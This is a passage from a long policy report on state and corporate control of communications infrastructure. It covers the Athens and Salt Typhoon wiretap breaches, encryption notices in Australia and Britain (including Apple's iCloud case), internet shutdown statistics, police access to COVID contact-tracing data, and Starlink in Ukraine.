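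The wiretap system's role in this case is well established, because the intruders' software ran on Ericsson's own intercept code. Vodafone could not have tapped phones for the police with the equipment it had bought, but the intruders were able to use the unused code. Who they were is much less certain. Vodafone removed the software as soon as it found it, which probably warned them. It also lost or destroyed several of the logs. A Greek regulator fined the company €76 million. In 2015 Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a former official at the American embassy, but no trial is known to have followed.

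The second case is much larger, and it is less clear what role the wiretap systems played. In 2024 American investigators found that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to the Chinese government, had broken into major phone companies. Nextgov's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) reports that the group breached at least nine American companies. The FBI confirmed that the hackers stole call records and a limited number of private communications, and copied some information that was subject to court-ordered police requests. A foreign intelligence service could use such information to learn whom the United States was watching.

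Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) quotes a senior FBI official who said that the hackers had reached the wiretap systems but had not necessarily entered through them. At two of the companies, forensic evidence showed them exploring other parts of the network first, so the wiretap systems were worth stealing from once the hackers were inside. EPIC (2025), an American privacy group, made a stronger claim, that the hack succeeded "by exploiting a system" that CALEA had required. The FBI's statements do not establish that the hackers used the wiretap systems to start taps of their own, as the intruders in Athens did.

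The FCC responded in January 2025 by ruling that CALEA requires carriers to secure their whole networks, as EPIC's *FCC Initiates Rulemaking to Secure Government Wiretap System* (2025) describes. The commission, under new leadership, rescinded the ruling that November.

### Requests and notices in Australia

CALEA sets out in advance what a known industry must build, whereas Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 lets agencies approach almost any communications company when they need help. A technical assistance request is for voluntary help. A technical assistance notice compels a company to help where it already can. A technical capability notice compels it to develop an ability it lacks, and only the Attorney-General can issue one, with the communications minister's approval. None of the three may require a "systemic weakness", meaning one that affects a whole class of technology.

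Police have relied almost entirely on the voluntary requests. InnovationAus' *Use of encryption powers doubles but still no terrorism cases*, citing the government's annual reports, gives 30 uses of the three powers together in 2021–22 and 66 in 2022–23, all 66 of them requests. The latest report, the Department of Home Affairs' *Telecommunications (Interception and Access) Act 1979 Annual Report 2024–25* (2026), lists 60 requests and two assistance notices for 2023–24, then 58 requests and no notices for 2024–25. Police obtained no capability notices from 2022–23 to 2024–25. The two assistance notices were the federal police's first, and only the New South Wales police had used compulsion before, according to InnovationAus' *AFP uses encryption powers to order technical assistance*.

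The numbers are slightly uncertain. The ombudsman counted 69 requests in 2023–24, according to Cyber Daily, nine more than the annual report listed. He also found several agencies asking companies for the same information, possibly because secrecy rules prevented them from telling one another. More seriously, the annual reports cover only police forces and the national criminal intelligence commission. ASIO, the domestic security service, can also issue assistance notices and seek capability notices, but its use of them is secret. As far as anyone outside the government can tell, therefore, capability notices have not been used.

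### Britain and Apple's encrypted backups

Britain also has a power called a technical capability notice, and has used it on one of the world's largest companies. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can give a company a notice requiring it to maintain the ability to help with investigations. The company is not allowed to reveal the notice.

Apple received such a notice in January 2025. Leaks to the press soon indicated that it targeted Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the keys to a customer's iCloud backups on the customer's own devices. Apple has no copy of those keys, so it cannot read the backups even with a warrant. Computer Weekly later reported that the notice covered all iCloud data. It based this on a court document that set out "assumed facts" for the purposes of argument.

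Apple did not build the access. In February it withdrew the feature in the United Kingdom, first for new users, and gave existing users time to switch it off, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*. This gave the government part of what it wanted, because Apple can again decrypt British customers' backups and police can request them with an ordinary warrant. Customers in other countries kept the feature and could still turn it on in November 2026, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

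The American government objected. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. A few weeks later the Home Office reportedly issued a second notice, which EFF (2025), a digital rights group, described as allegedly limited to British users. Apple had been challenging the first notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for national security cases. That claim ended in October 2025 because of what the tribunal later called a change of circumstances. The timing suggests that this was the new notice. Apple brought another claim in July 2026, and Liberty (2026), which is suing over the same powers alongside Privacy International, was formally told of it soon afterwards.

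Throughout, the government would neither confirm nor deny that any notice existed. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal rejected that position on 19 November 2026 in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026). The judgment records that the government had let Apple brief the American vice-president and attorney general about the matter. The judges also inferred that the government had authorised officials to brief the press (Crane, 2026, *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case*). They held that the government had failed to show how public confirmation would harm national security, and found that it "has given Apple a technical capability notice" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*).

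The notice's content is still secret, and the tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. The public learned of this notice only through leaks, a diplomatic quarrel and two lawsuits, even though the company was willing to fight it. Other companies may have received notices and complied, and the public would have no way of knowing.

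### Whether an unused power explains voluntary help

An Australian company knows that if it turns down a request, the police can follow with a notice, at least for anything it can already do. If companies agree to requests because of this, the power to issue notices affects them even when no notice is issued, and a count of notices badly understates that power. The satellite companies that withheld pictures of the Iran war at Washington's request may have complied for the same reason.

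The Australian figures do not confirm the theory, though it is plausible, because companies have other reasons to help. Of the 58 requests in 2024–25, 23 concerned homicide and related offences, where few companies would want to be seen obstructing the police. The act also protects companies from civil liability for what they do under a request. Requests often support a warrant that the police already hold, so those cases already involve some legal compulsion.

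The two notices of 2023–24 do not seem to have been punishment for a refusal either, since the federal police, who issued both, made no voluntary requests that year. The police may have expected a refusal, or the recipient, which Anderson describes as a carrier, may have preferred an order it could point to if a customer complained.

Two Australian intelligence agencies, the Signals Directorate and the Secret Intelligence Service, can ask companies for voluntary help but cannot compel it by issuing notices. If companies refused these agencies more often than they refused the police, who can issue notices, the threat of compulsion would be the likely reason. But neither agency publishes its requests, and the police reports do not count refusals.

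A capability notice is a much weaker threat. A company can insist that a retired judge and a technical expert review the proposal first, and it can go to court afterwards. Apple's response shows that a company may also withdraw a product rather than alter it. A government that expects such resistance has good reason to ask for cooperation first and avoid issuing a notice, whether or not the company fears one.

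## Internet shutdowns from Egypt in 2011 to 2026

In January 2011, during mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak, Egypt's government cut the country off from the internet. Mubarak lost power the following month anyway. Governments had interfered with networks before. An early count in Brookings' *The Dictators' Digital Dilemma* found 606 incidents involving 99 countries since 1995, including disconnections and the blocking of large amounts of traffic. Cutting off a whole population was still rare in 2011, but some form of shutdown now happens in dozens of countries every year.

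An internet shutdown disconnects everyone in a place, so the government does not need to know who they are, as it would to wiretap them. It needs either the cooperation of the companies that run the network or control of the point where traffic enters the country.

### How a government cuts access

Most shutdowns begin with an order to internet service providers, the companies that connect homes and phones to the network. Providers often accept in their licences that they may have to suspend service on request, according to Freyburg and Garbe's *Blocking the Bottleneck* (2018). A provider can obey by switching off equipment, changing its routing, or no longer translating website names into the numerical addresses that computers use.

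The internet consists of thousands of separately run networks, and each one announces to its neighbours which addresses it can deliver traffic to. If a provider withdraws its announcements, other networks can no longer reach its customers. This is effective, but anyone monitoring the announcements can see them disappear.

Iran uses a less visible method at its international gateway. TIC, the state company that controls the gateway, leaves the announcements in place but sets its equipment to discard the traffic. Anyone watching only the announcements would think the country was still connected. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (2026) detected the loss by sending test traffic from five places around the world and checking which Iranian addresses answered.

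A mobile operator can shut down the internet in one district by turning off data at the masts that serve it, while leaving phone calls working. Providers can also slow a connection until it is useless, which is called throttling. Togo throttled connections after protests in 2025, from 9 a.m. to midnight every day between 1 July and 5 September.

Encryption has made these blunt methods more attractive. Fletcher and Hayes-Birchler explain in *Is remote measurement a better assessment of internet censorship than expert analysis?* that a censor often cannot see which page of an encrypted website somebody is reading. The censor must block all of Wikipedia, for example, or none of it. People can reach a blocked site through a virtual private network, which sends their traffic through a computer elsewhere, but not if they have no internet connection.

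### What the yearly counts measure

Access Now, a digital rights group, publishes the most widely used count of internet shutdowns. It defines a shutdown as an "intentional disruption of Internet or electronic communications" that makes them inaccessible or effectively unusable for a particular population or place. The count includes throttling and the blocking of messaging apps and social media, so many entries are not blackouts.

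*Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) reports that Access Now and its partners recorded at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the highest total so far, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Myanmar (95) and India (65) accounted for just over half of the 2025 total. Armed conflict was the most common trigger, with 125 shutdowns, followed by protests and political instability, with 64. Elections triggered 12 and school or university exams 11. Some shutdowns had more than one trigger.

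The number of shutdowns is a poor guide to how much access people lost. Access Now counts each exam period as one shutdown, so its count of six exam shutdowns in Iraq in 2025 covers 36 nationwide disruptions and 16 in the Kurdistan region. The Internet Society's separate tracker, *Internet Shutdowns*, listed only 96 shutdowns in 14 countries between January 2025 and January 2026. Some of the long-term increase in recorded shutdowns may come from better detection, since Access Now's coalition has grown from about 70 organisations in 2016 to more than 366.

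A country's total can include shutdowns that its own government did not impose. Foreign actors caused 18 of the 2025 shutdowns, and one in the Central African Republic was a side effect of a shutdown in neighbouring Cameroon.

### Iran, Russia and other recent cases

Iran cut internet access during the fuel-price protests of 2019, the protests of 2022 and the war of June 2025. In 2026 it imposed two nationwide shutdowns within two months. The first lasted from 8 to 25 January, during mass protests. By 12 February a rights group had confirmed 7,002 killings in the unrest and was still investigating more than 11,000 other cases.

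The second shutdown began when the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026) cites measurements showing that connectivity fell to about 4% of its usual level, and to about 1% after a day. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*, which dates the start to 1 March, found that the shutdown lasted 86 days, the longest yet documented in Iran. The networks that stayed reachable behind the gateway included the state's main network and the core of the mobile system. For most of this period, Planet also delayed or withheld its satellite pictures of Iran, which further limited what people outside the country could see of events there.

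Russia turned off mobile internet in parts of Moscow during protests in 2019. Its disruptions in 2025 were far more widespread, and Access Now's *Breaking records, breaking connections* (2026) links them to alleged drone threats and major political events. The drone explanation is plausible, because drones can communicate over mobile networks, but it does not explain the cuts around political events. Russia has also drawn up lists of sites that stay reachable when the rest of the mobile internet is off. These lists make a shutdown less disruptive for the government, because people can keep using the services it considers essential.

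Shutdowns do not always hide what a government is doing. In October 2025 Tanzania imposed a five-day nationwide blackout while its police attacked protesters, but people recorded the violence and released the evidence later. In January 2025 Myanmar's army cut phone and internet service in Tamu township while bombing nearby towns. An aid worker told reporters that people had started going into underground shelters whenever the signal dropped, because they took it as a sign of an air strike.

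Satellite internet gives people another way around a shutdown, because the signal does not pass through a domestic provider. Governments and armed groups have responded by seizing terminals and using jammers. Rosson and Anthonio count 14 shutdowns of satellite internet in seven countries in 2025, up from four in 2024. A satellite company can also withdraw service, as happened with Starlink in Ukraine.

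### Capacity and use

The Digital Society Project, which works with the V-Dem democracy institute at the University of Gothenburg, asks experts separately about a government's capacity to shut down the internet and how often it does so. This lets it identify countries that could cut access but never do. *Digital Society Survey Codebook* (Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues, 2026) contains both questions. Experts rate how much of the country's internet access the government could technically shut down, "independent of whether it actually does so in practice", from 0 for none to 4 for all or almost all. They also rate how often the government shuts down access, from 0 for extremely often to 4 for never or almost never. A government that scores 4 on both could shut down all or almost all access but never or almost never does.

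A statistical model produces these scores by combining the judgements of experts, usually five or more per country. Mechkova and colleagues strongly advise against using the point estimates where three or fewer experts answered. Capacity is also much harder to judge than practice, because experts have to guess whether a government could impose a national blackout unless the country has already had one. This could make capacity and practice look more closely connected than they are.

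Fletcher and Hayes-Birchler compared expert ratings with Access Now's data, which combine technical measurements with human checks. They found that Access Now was less likely than the experts to report censorship where there was none, but more likely to miss real censorship, especially in very repressive countries in the Middle East and Central Asia. Access Now's data alone are therefore not enough to establish that a government isn't using its ability to shut down the internet.

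State ownership of an internet provider is a rough measure of a government's capacity to shut down the internet, and it does not depend on anyone's opinion. Freyburg and Garbe used it to study all 33 national elections in mainland sub-Saharan Africa and Madagascar from 2014 to 2016. They recorded whether the state held a majority stake in at least one internet provider, whether the country was an autocracy, and whether people outside the government had committed election violence. They counted social media blocks and throttling as shutdowns, and found shutdowns at ten of the elections.

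Their coded data give the following pattern:

| | Elections in autocracies | Elections in democracies |
|---|---|---|
| State owns most of at least one provider | 6 of 6 had a shutdown | 0 of 14 |
| State does not | 3 of 5 | 1 of 8 |

Freyburg and Garbe conclude that state ownership of internet providers matters, because every autocracy that owned a provider imposed a shutdown during elections, whether or not there was violence. Where the state did not own one, shutdowns happened at all four violent elections and none of the nine peaceful ones.

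But regime type explains far more of the pattern than ownership does. There were shutdowns at nine of the 11 elections in autocracies and at one of the 22 in democracies. The one in a democracy was in Gabon, which other indexes class as an autocracy. The only evidence that ownership matters within autocracies is two peaceful elections without a shutdown. Some country names differ between the article's tables, although the totals match.

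In each of the fourteen elections in the top right of the table, a democratic government controlled an internet provider but did not use it to cut access, even though three of the elections were violent. These elections are the closest thing here to a count of remote controls that governments had but did not use.

Private ownership did not prevent shutdowns. The Republic of Congo's three providers, all private, cut service in 2016 after the interior minister asked them to. One belonged to an Indian company and another to a South African company, both expanding in Africa, and the third's owner came from a family said to be close to the president. In Uganda that year, the major providers blocked social media on polling day, but Vodafone Uganda, whose main owners were British and Dutch, stayed connected. Freyburg and Garbe suggest that companies from established democracies face more pressure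 at home to refuse shutdown requests, though one company in one election is too little evidence to establish that.

Later research also links shutdowns to less democratic government. *Destination Unreachable* (2023), by Bischof and colleagues, examined outages worldwide. According to Lantern, a site that summarises research on censorship, the study found that countries with shutdowns had a median score of 0.151 on V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.465 for countries with neither shutdowns nor accidental outages. Shutdowns were also significantly more common where state-owned providers held over half of the country's internet addresses. Accidental outages were not significantly more common there, so more frequent failures on state-run networks do not explain the difference. In *Shutting It Down*, Muthayan found that both poorer countries and less democratic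 ones were more likely to impose shutdowns.

It is less clear whether shutdowns achieve what governments want. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) found that digital repression lowers the risk of protest in dictatorships. But it also counted surveillance and online propaganda as digital repression, and these may account for much of the effect. Research cited by Fletcher and Hayes-Birchler found that shutdowns tend to make violence more likely. A government may still order a shutdown if it mainly wants to hide its own violence.

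### The American powers

The United States has at least two powers that could support a shutdown. Section 706 of the Communications Act (section 606 in the U.S. Code) is a wartime power. SOP 303 is a federal procedure for shutting down mobile phone service. It gives officials steps to follow, which is part of what the statute lacks. Neither power is known to have been used to cut Americans off from the internet.

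In the best-known American case, BART, which runs trains in the San Francisco area, cut mobile phone service on part of its system in 2011. The transit agency made that decision itself, so Americans lost service without the president using section 706.

Access Now's 2025 list of countries with shutdowns includes the United States for the first time, with one entry. The list also counts blocks on single apps, so the entry is not evidence that anyone used section 706 or SOP 303.

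The African elections suggest that democracy is one reason for the restraint, since democracies rarely cut access even when they own a provider. But competitive elections have not prevented shutdowns in India. *Free Discontinuity Regression* (2023) cites a count of at least 646 there between 2018 and 2023, more than in any other country. Many were local and had modest aims. In September 2021, for example, Rajasthan's state government cut access to stop cheating in an exam for teachers.

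The level of government that can give the order probably matters. A cabinet secretary who ordered shutter control would have to answer for it nationally, but a state government in India can, on its own authority, suspend internet access in a limited area for a day without most of the country noticing.

### Whether one shutdown makes the next easier

York argues in *Digital Hopes, Real Power* (2026) that shutdowns have gone from rare to routine and that authorities increasingly treat them as a standard response to political tension. The number of countries with at least one shutdown rose from 28 in 2016 to 52 in 2025, according to The Wire's *India, Asia-Pacific and the Surge of Internet Shutdowns in 2025*. Of the shutdowns in 2025, 75 across 33 countries continued into 2026, and Rosson and Anthonio report in *Deliberately forgotten* (2026) that indefinite shutdowns are increasing every year.

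Exam shutdowns are the best evidence that shutdowns become a habit, because exams recur every year and pose no threat to a government. They are meant to prevent cheating, whereas governments usually justify shutdowns on grounds of national security or public safety. Kenya blocked Telegram during school exams in 2025 for the third year in a row. Syria's new government kept the nationwide exam shutdowns that the Assad regime had started. In October 2026, Access Now was still urging governments across the Middle East and North Africa to stop exam shutdowns (*#NoExamShutdown*, 2026).

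The evidence is weaker for political shutdowns. A government may cut access repeatedly because it faces repeated protests or a long war, not because earlier shutdowns gave it practice. The worldwide total rose by only 5% in 2024 and 3% in 2025. Election shutdowns show no clear increase. Ten of the 33 African elections in 2014–2016 had shutdowns, Garbe (2023) gives a share of one-third for 2015–2020, and Access Now counted 12 election shutdowns worldwide in both 2024 and 2025. Iran's second shutdown of 2026 came only five weeks after the first and lasted almost five times as long, but a war had begun in between.

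Shutdowns seem to keep working after governments have used them. Civilians learned to correct the GPS error cheaply, but most people in a blackout have no other way to get online. Governments can also act against the alternatives that exist, as they have with satellite terminals.

The economic cost of shutdowns could discourage governments from imposing them, but the estimates are too rough to show how much. *Internet Shutdowns Shutting Down Democracy* (Miner, Natsika and Lindberg, 2024) cites a loss of $1.9 billion for India in the first half of 2023 alone. In January 2026 the Internet Society put the loss for all the countries it tracks at about $83 million over twelve months. The most common method estimates losses from the size of the digital economy and does not measure the effect on local businesses. Cost may have influenced the type of shutdown more than the decision to impose one.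 Algeria and Jordan block only messaging apps during exams, which does much less damage than turning off the whole internet.

Court challenges to shutdowns have had some success. In 2025 the court of ECOWAS, a group of West African states, ruled that a shutdown in Senegal had been unlawful. Senegal had imposed five politically motivated shutdowns in three years, according to Polity's *Internet shutdowns are increasing dramatically in Africa* (2026), but it does not appear in Access Now's list for 2025. Bangladesh, where lawmakers proposed a ban that year, is also absent from the list. One year without a shutdown is too short to show that either the ruling or the proposal made a difference. In Kenya, campaigners have challenged four shutdowns in the High Court, but the country still had three in 2025.

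International promises have not visibly reduced internet shutdowns. In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, which commits all member states to refrain from shutdowns, but the number of shutdowns in 2025 was the highest on record.

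## Contact-tracing apps and police access, 2020 to 2022

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, governments began offering phone apps to help find people who had been near someone infected. The apps had the same purpose, and many of them appeared within a few months of each other, but they stored different data and came under different laws. Comparing them is therefore close to a natural experiment on how the use of a technology expands beyond its original purpose. Records of who was near whom can also help police investigate a murder, and police in Singapore and Germany asked for such records.

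### What the apps recorded

Most of the apps used Bluetooth, the short-range radio that connects phones to headphones. Each phone broadcast an identifier that changed regularly and stored the identifiers it received from nearby phones. The designs differed in who could link an identifier to a person.

In a centralised app, the health authority could identify the people an infected user had been near. Users of Singapore's TraceTogether, released in March 2020, registered their contact details with the government. If they tested positive, they handed over the identifiers their phones had collected, and the health ministry converted these into phone numbers. *Contact Tracing Mobile Apps for COVID-19* (2020) pointed out that the government could in theory also follow people's movements by putting Bluetooth receivers in public places, but found no reason to think it was trying to. Australia's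 COVIDSafe was also centralised.

Apple and Google offered a decentralised design, in which the matching happens on the phone. Under Google's *Exposure Notification Cryptography Specification* (2020), each phone generates a random key every day and uses it to compute the identifiers it broadcasts. Someone who tests positive uploads their recent keys, typically for the last 14 days, and a server sends them to every participating phone. Each phone recomputes the identifiers from those keys and can warn its owner if it has received any of them. The health authority does not automatically find out who received a warning, and the keys of people who never test positive stay on their phones.

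Germany had an app of this kind, the Corona-Warn-App, but many of its states also paid for Luca, which replaced the paper guest lists in restaurants. When a guest checked in, Luca made an encrypted record of the visit. According to Science Media Center's *Luca-App*, the restaurant could not read these records, but if a guest turned out to be infected, the restaurant could release them to the local health office, which could decrypt them.

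| System | What police could obtain | Whether it identified people |
|---|---|---|
| TraceTogether | A user's close contacts over 25 days, from the device or from an earlier upload, but no locations | Yes, because the government could decrypt the log and look up the contacts |
| Luca | Everyone who had checked in at a venue in the last 30 days, with times | Yes, by name, address and phone number, once a health office had decrypted the records |
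| COVIDSafe | Users' registration details, and the contacts of infected users who had uploaded their logs | Yes |
| Apple and Google's design | From the server, random keys of infected users; from a phone, about 14 days of its own keys and the identifiers it had received | No |

Police who extracted the records from two phones running Apple and Google's system could in principle check whether the phones had been close together. But they would need to already have both phones, so the system would not help them find an unknown witness.

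### Singapore's promise and its exception

Singapore turned down Apple and Google's system because it did not give the government information it wanted. In June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of digital government, said that human contact tracers needed to know when, where and from whom somebody had caught the virus (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Skype Interview*, 2020).

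That month he also promised that the government would use the data "purely for contact tracing, period", as MustShareNews reports. The police had already used their ordinary powers to request TraceTogether data for their investigation into the fatal stabbing of a jogger on 10 May. The suspect did not have the app on his phone, and Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs (2021) later told parliament that the request had produced nothing useful. The police did not tell Balakrishnan about the request, and he noticed a potential problem only in October, according to Techgoondu (2021).

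The public learned that police could use TraceTogether data on 4 January 2021, after a member of parliament asked about it. Tan (2021), in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, answered for the home affairs ministry that the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC) let police obtain any data for a criminal investigation, including TraceTogether's. Asia Law Network's *Why is everyone suddenly buzzing about TraceTogether?* quotes the relevant section, which lets an officer order someone to produce a copy of data as long as the officer considers it "necessary or desirable". The next day Balakrishnan (2021), in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, told parliament, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier."

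Few people formally left the programme. About 78% of residents were taking part when Balakrishnan spoke. By the end of April, about 92% of everyone over the age of six was taking part, and only 1,155 users had asked to deregister (Balakrishnan, 2021, *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration*). These numbers probably understate the loss of trust, because people who used a Bluetooth token instead of the app could leave it at home without deregistering. People also had a reason to stay registered, since the government had announced plans to require the app or token for entry to many public places.

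Parliament passed a law on 2 February, one day after the government introduced it. The law let police use contact-tracing data only for seven categories of serious crime, listed in Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021):

- unlawful use or possession of explosives, corrosive substances, firearms or dangerous weapons
- terrorism
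- causing or concealing a death, or deliberately inflicting a life-threatening injury
- drug offences that carry the death penalty
- escape from custody by someone likely to cause imminent harm
- kidnapping and hostage-taking
- serious sexual assault, such as rape

An official who used the data for anything else faced a fine of up to S$20,000, two years in prison, or both. Parliament of Singapore's *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021) let people refuse an order that fell outside the seven categories and barred ministers from lengthening the list by regulation. The law removed much of the access that police had, but it confirmed an exception that Balakrishnan had ruled out in June. Some members of parliament wanted a longer list that included molestation, but the home affairs ministry refused.

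Fourteen months later, in April 2022, Shanmugam confirmed in *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* (2022) that the murder inquiry was still the only one in which the police had asked for the data. In February 2023 the government stopped collecting data, but it kept users' names and phone numbers and kept the system ready in case a more dangerous variant emerged, according to Gov.sg's *Exiting the Acute Phase of Pandemic*. TraceTogether lay dormant for about a year, until the government dismantled it in early 2024 and deleted all the data except those from the murder case. The police will keep those data indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction or sentence, according to *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024) by Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information.

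### The restaurant in Mainz

In November 2020, Germany added a clause to its federal Infection Protection Act that banned the use of contact-tracing data for anything other than contact tracing. The country's best-known case of police seeking such data came a year later. On 29 November 2021, a man suffered severe head injuries in a fall outside a restaurant in Mainz, and he died a few days later. Police and prosecutors wanted witnesses, so they asked the local health office for the restaurant's records from the Luca app.

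The health office obtained the details of 21 guests from Luca's operator and passed them to the police, who contacted and questioned the guests. It reportedly did this by simulating an infection at the restaurant (Murphy, 2022, *Germany's Covid tracing app data used illegally by police*). If so, the encryption worked as designed, and the officials got past it with a false entry because the system could not check whether anyone was ill.

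The state's data protection commissioner opened proceedings in January 2022. In LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz's *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft* (2022), he called the law unambiguous and said the authorities had either not known it or disregarded it. By then the authorities had admitted that using the contact data was not permitted, and the prosecutors apologised.

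Two months later, the official view had changed. The chief prosecutor's office in Koblenz, which supervises the Mainz prosecutors, reviewed the files and concluded that the prosecutors had acted lawfully. The state's justice minister offered to explain the reasoning about Mainz only in a closed session (Ministerium der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz, 2022). The office's reasoning in three other cases is public. It weighed the guests' privacy against the seriousness of the crime and decided in the investigators' favor. The commissioner had read the clause as forbidding such weighing.

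All the other cases in the review involved paper guest lists. Investigators used them after two attempted killings and a suspected gang theft, and to identify a man accused of sexually insulting a waitress. The Koblenz office rejected only the last use, and prosecutors dropped that case. In a fifth case, prosecutors obtained a judge's order for lists that predated the ban. So the same prosecutors, under the same law, used paper lists more often than Luca. This may be because anyone can read a paper list, while Luca's records were useless without the health office. But nobody reported how many restaurants in the state still used paper, so the difference may mean little.

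Interest in Luca's data extended beyond Mainz. In a question printed in Senat von Berlin's *Datenabfragen durch Sicherheitsbehörden bei Luca-App-Betreibern und Gesundheitsämtern* (2022), a member of Berlin's parliament wrote that Luca's operators had confirmed regular requests from security agencies despite the ban. Bavarian officials knew of no Luca cases, according to the Bayerischer Landtag. Rhineland-Palatinate, the state that includes Mainz, stopped requiring restaurants to collect contact details in February 2022 and cancelled its contract with Luca.

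### Australia's ban and its inspectors

Within weeks of releasing COVIDSafe in April 2020, Australia banned the use of the app's data for anything but contact tracing, with a few exceptions such as investigating breaches of the ban. From 16 May, breaking the ban was an offence. It was also an offence to make anyone install the app, or to upload a person's data without consent. The privacy commissioner had to report on compliance every six months, and the inspector-general who oversees the intelligence agencies separately checked those agencies' compliance.

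Falk's (2020) *COVIDSafe Report May–November 2020*, the first report, recorded no complaints and no data breaches. Her office had contacted an estate agent and a sports body about possible violations, and both stopped what they were doing. The inspector-general found that intelligence agencies had collected some COVIDSafe data while lawfully collecting other data. iTnews' *COVIDSafe data 'incidentally' collected by intelligence agencies in first six months* gives the execution of warrants as an example. An agency that copied a suspect's phone might copy the app's log with everything else. The law permitted this incidental collection, and the inspector-general found no evidence that any agency had decrypted or used the data.

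Falk (2022), in *COVIDSafe Report May–November 2022*, repeated that finding after the government shut the app down in August 2022. She also reported that the health department had deleted all the data in the central store. Her office had identified 20 medium and 23 low privacy risks in how state and territory health authorities handled the data, but concluded that the authorities were complying with the law's rules on data use.

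The ban was hardly tested, however. A user's contact log reached the central store only if the user tested positive and agreed to upload it, and Information Age reported that the app had picked up just 779 cases by mid-2021. When the privacy commissioner's staff inspected the states and territories, they found that only three of the health authorities had ever looked at the data. Australian police may have left COVIDSafe alone because of the ban, or because it was very unlikely to contain anything they needed.

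### Whether design, law or promises limited the police

Singapore's promise was the weakest of these limits. Balakrishnan made it after the police had requested the data, and it did not change their powers. An opposition member quoted by The Workers' Party (2021) asked why nobody in the government had corrected the assurances, which several ministers had been giving for months. But because of the promise, one fruitless request became a scandal, which led the government to restrict police access by law.

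The effect of that law is hard to measure. The police made one request in the eleven months before it and none in the fourteen months after, a difference that could easily be chance. The lack of later requests is slightly stronger evidence of an effect than those counts suggest, because many more people carried the app or token by then, so the data would have been more useful than in May 2020.

Germany and Australia had similar bans but different results. In Mainz, investigators needed only a cooperative health office, and the commissioner stepped in after they had questioned the guests. Australia had criminal penalties and regular inspections from the start, which probably made officials more careful. But German restaurants were collecting names through Luca every evening, while COVIDSafe's central store was nearly empty, so police had less to gain from breaking the ban in Australia.

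The best evidence that technical limits work also comes from Germany, where the same police could have sought data from either Luca or the Corona-Warn-App, which used Apple and Google's system. 9to5Mac (2022) noted that this system could not have helped in Mainz because it does not track locations. It also held no names for a health office to release. No police force is publicly known to have obtained a list of someone's contacts from an app built on that system.

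In *A Critique of the Google Apple Exposure Notification (GAEN) Framework*, Hoepman (2020) disputes that the protection was truly technical, arguing that Apple and Google had built "a dormant functionality for mass surveillance" into their operating systems. For example, police could report a murder victim's phone as infected, and every phone that had been near it would find a match. Ordinarily only the phones' owners would see the warning, but a health authority could write its app to send each match and the user's identity to a government server. Apple and Google could refuse to approve such an app, so the protection depended partly on the two companies keeping the promise, made in Google's *COVID-19 Exposure Notification Using Bluetooth Low Energy*, that only health authorities would use the system, and only for the pandemic.

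The design made police use much harder, though Hoepman is right that it did not make it impossible. A government would have had to rewrite its app, get the new version past Apple and Google, and install it on millions of phones before a crime took place. By contrast, investigators in Mainz only had to persuade one office after the event. The design kept the same information from contact tracers as from the police, which is why Singapore would not accept it.

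These conclusions rest on two confirmed police uses of app data, one in Singapore and one in Germany, and others may have stayed secret. Singapore's police could order the production of data without going to a judge, so their conduct is weak evidence of how police elsewhere would act. Investigators also had other sources, including the phone location records that carriers keep, and governments abandoned most of the apps within three years, before police had much time to get used to using them. Governments also chose their own designs, and those more worried about privacy were more likely both to adopt Apple and Google's system and to restrain their police. The design itself may therefore have done less to limit police use than it seems.

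## Controls held by manufacturers: Starlink, weapons, tractors and buses, 2022 to 2026

Many manufacturers stay connected to machines they have already sold, usually for commercial reasons. A bus maker sends software updates over the mobile network, a tractor company collects engine readings so that a dealer can bring the right part, and a satellite internet company checks that its customer has paid. Any of these connections can become a remote control, as the updates to EchoStar's video recorders could. Diagnostic data often include the machine's position, and a company can suspend a subscription in seconds.

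A government can order or ask a manufacturer to use a control built into its products, or have hackers break in. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese companies to support the state's intelligence work, which is one reason European officials worry about Chinese equipment. A company can also act alone, as SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, reportedly did in Ukraine in 2022.

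### Starlink over Crimea and Kherson in 2022

SpaceX runs Starlink, a network of more than 10,000 small satellites that provides internet access through a portable dish called a terminal. The company decides where the service works and can cut off a single terminal or a whole area. Ukraine began receiving terminals within days of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and its army came to depend on them for drone video and contact between units.

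Two different incidents that autumn are often both described as Musk "switching off" Starlink. In the first, he refused to activate it for Ukrainian naval drones heading for the Russian fleet in Crimea. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk originally said that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off coverage near the coast. Isaacson corrected his account after Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it. Musk later said that American sanctions barred SpaceX from serving Crimea without the government's permission. The Insider's *No connection*, written in 2026, still says the service was turned off, but the corrected version has better support.

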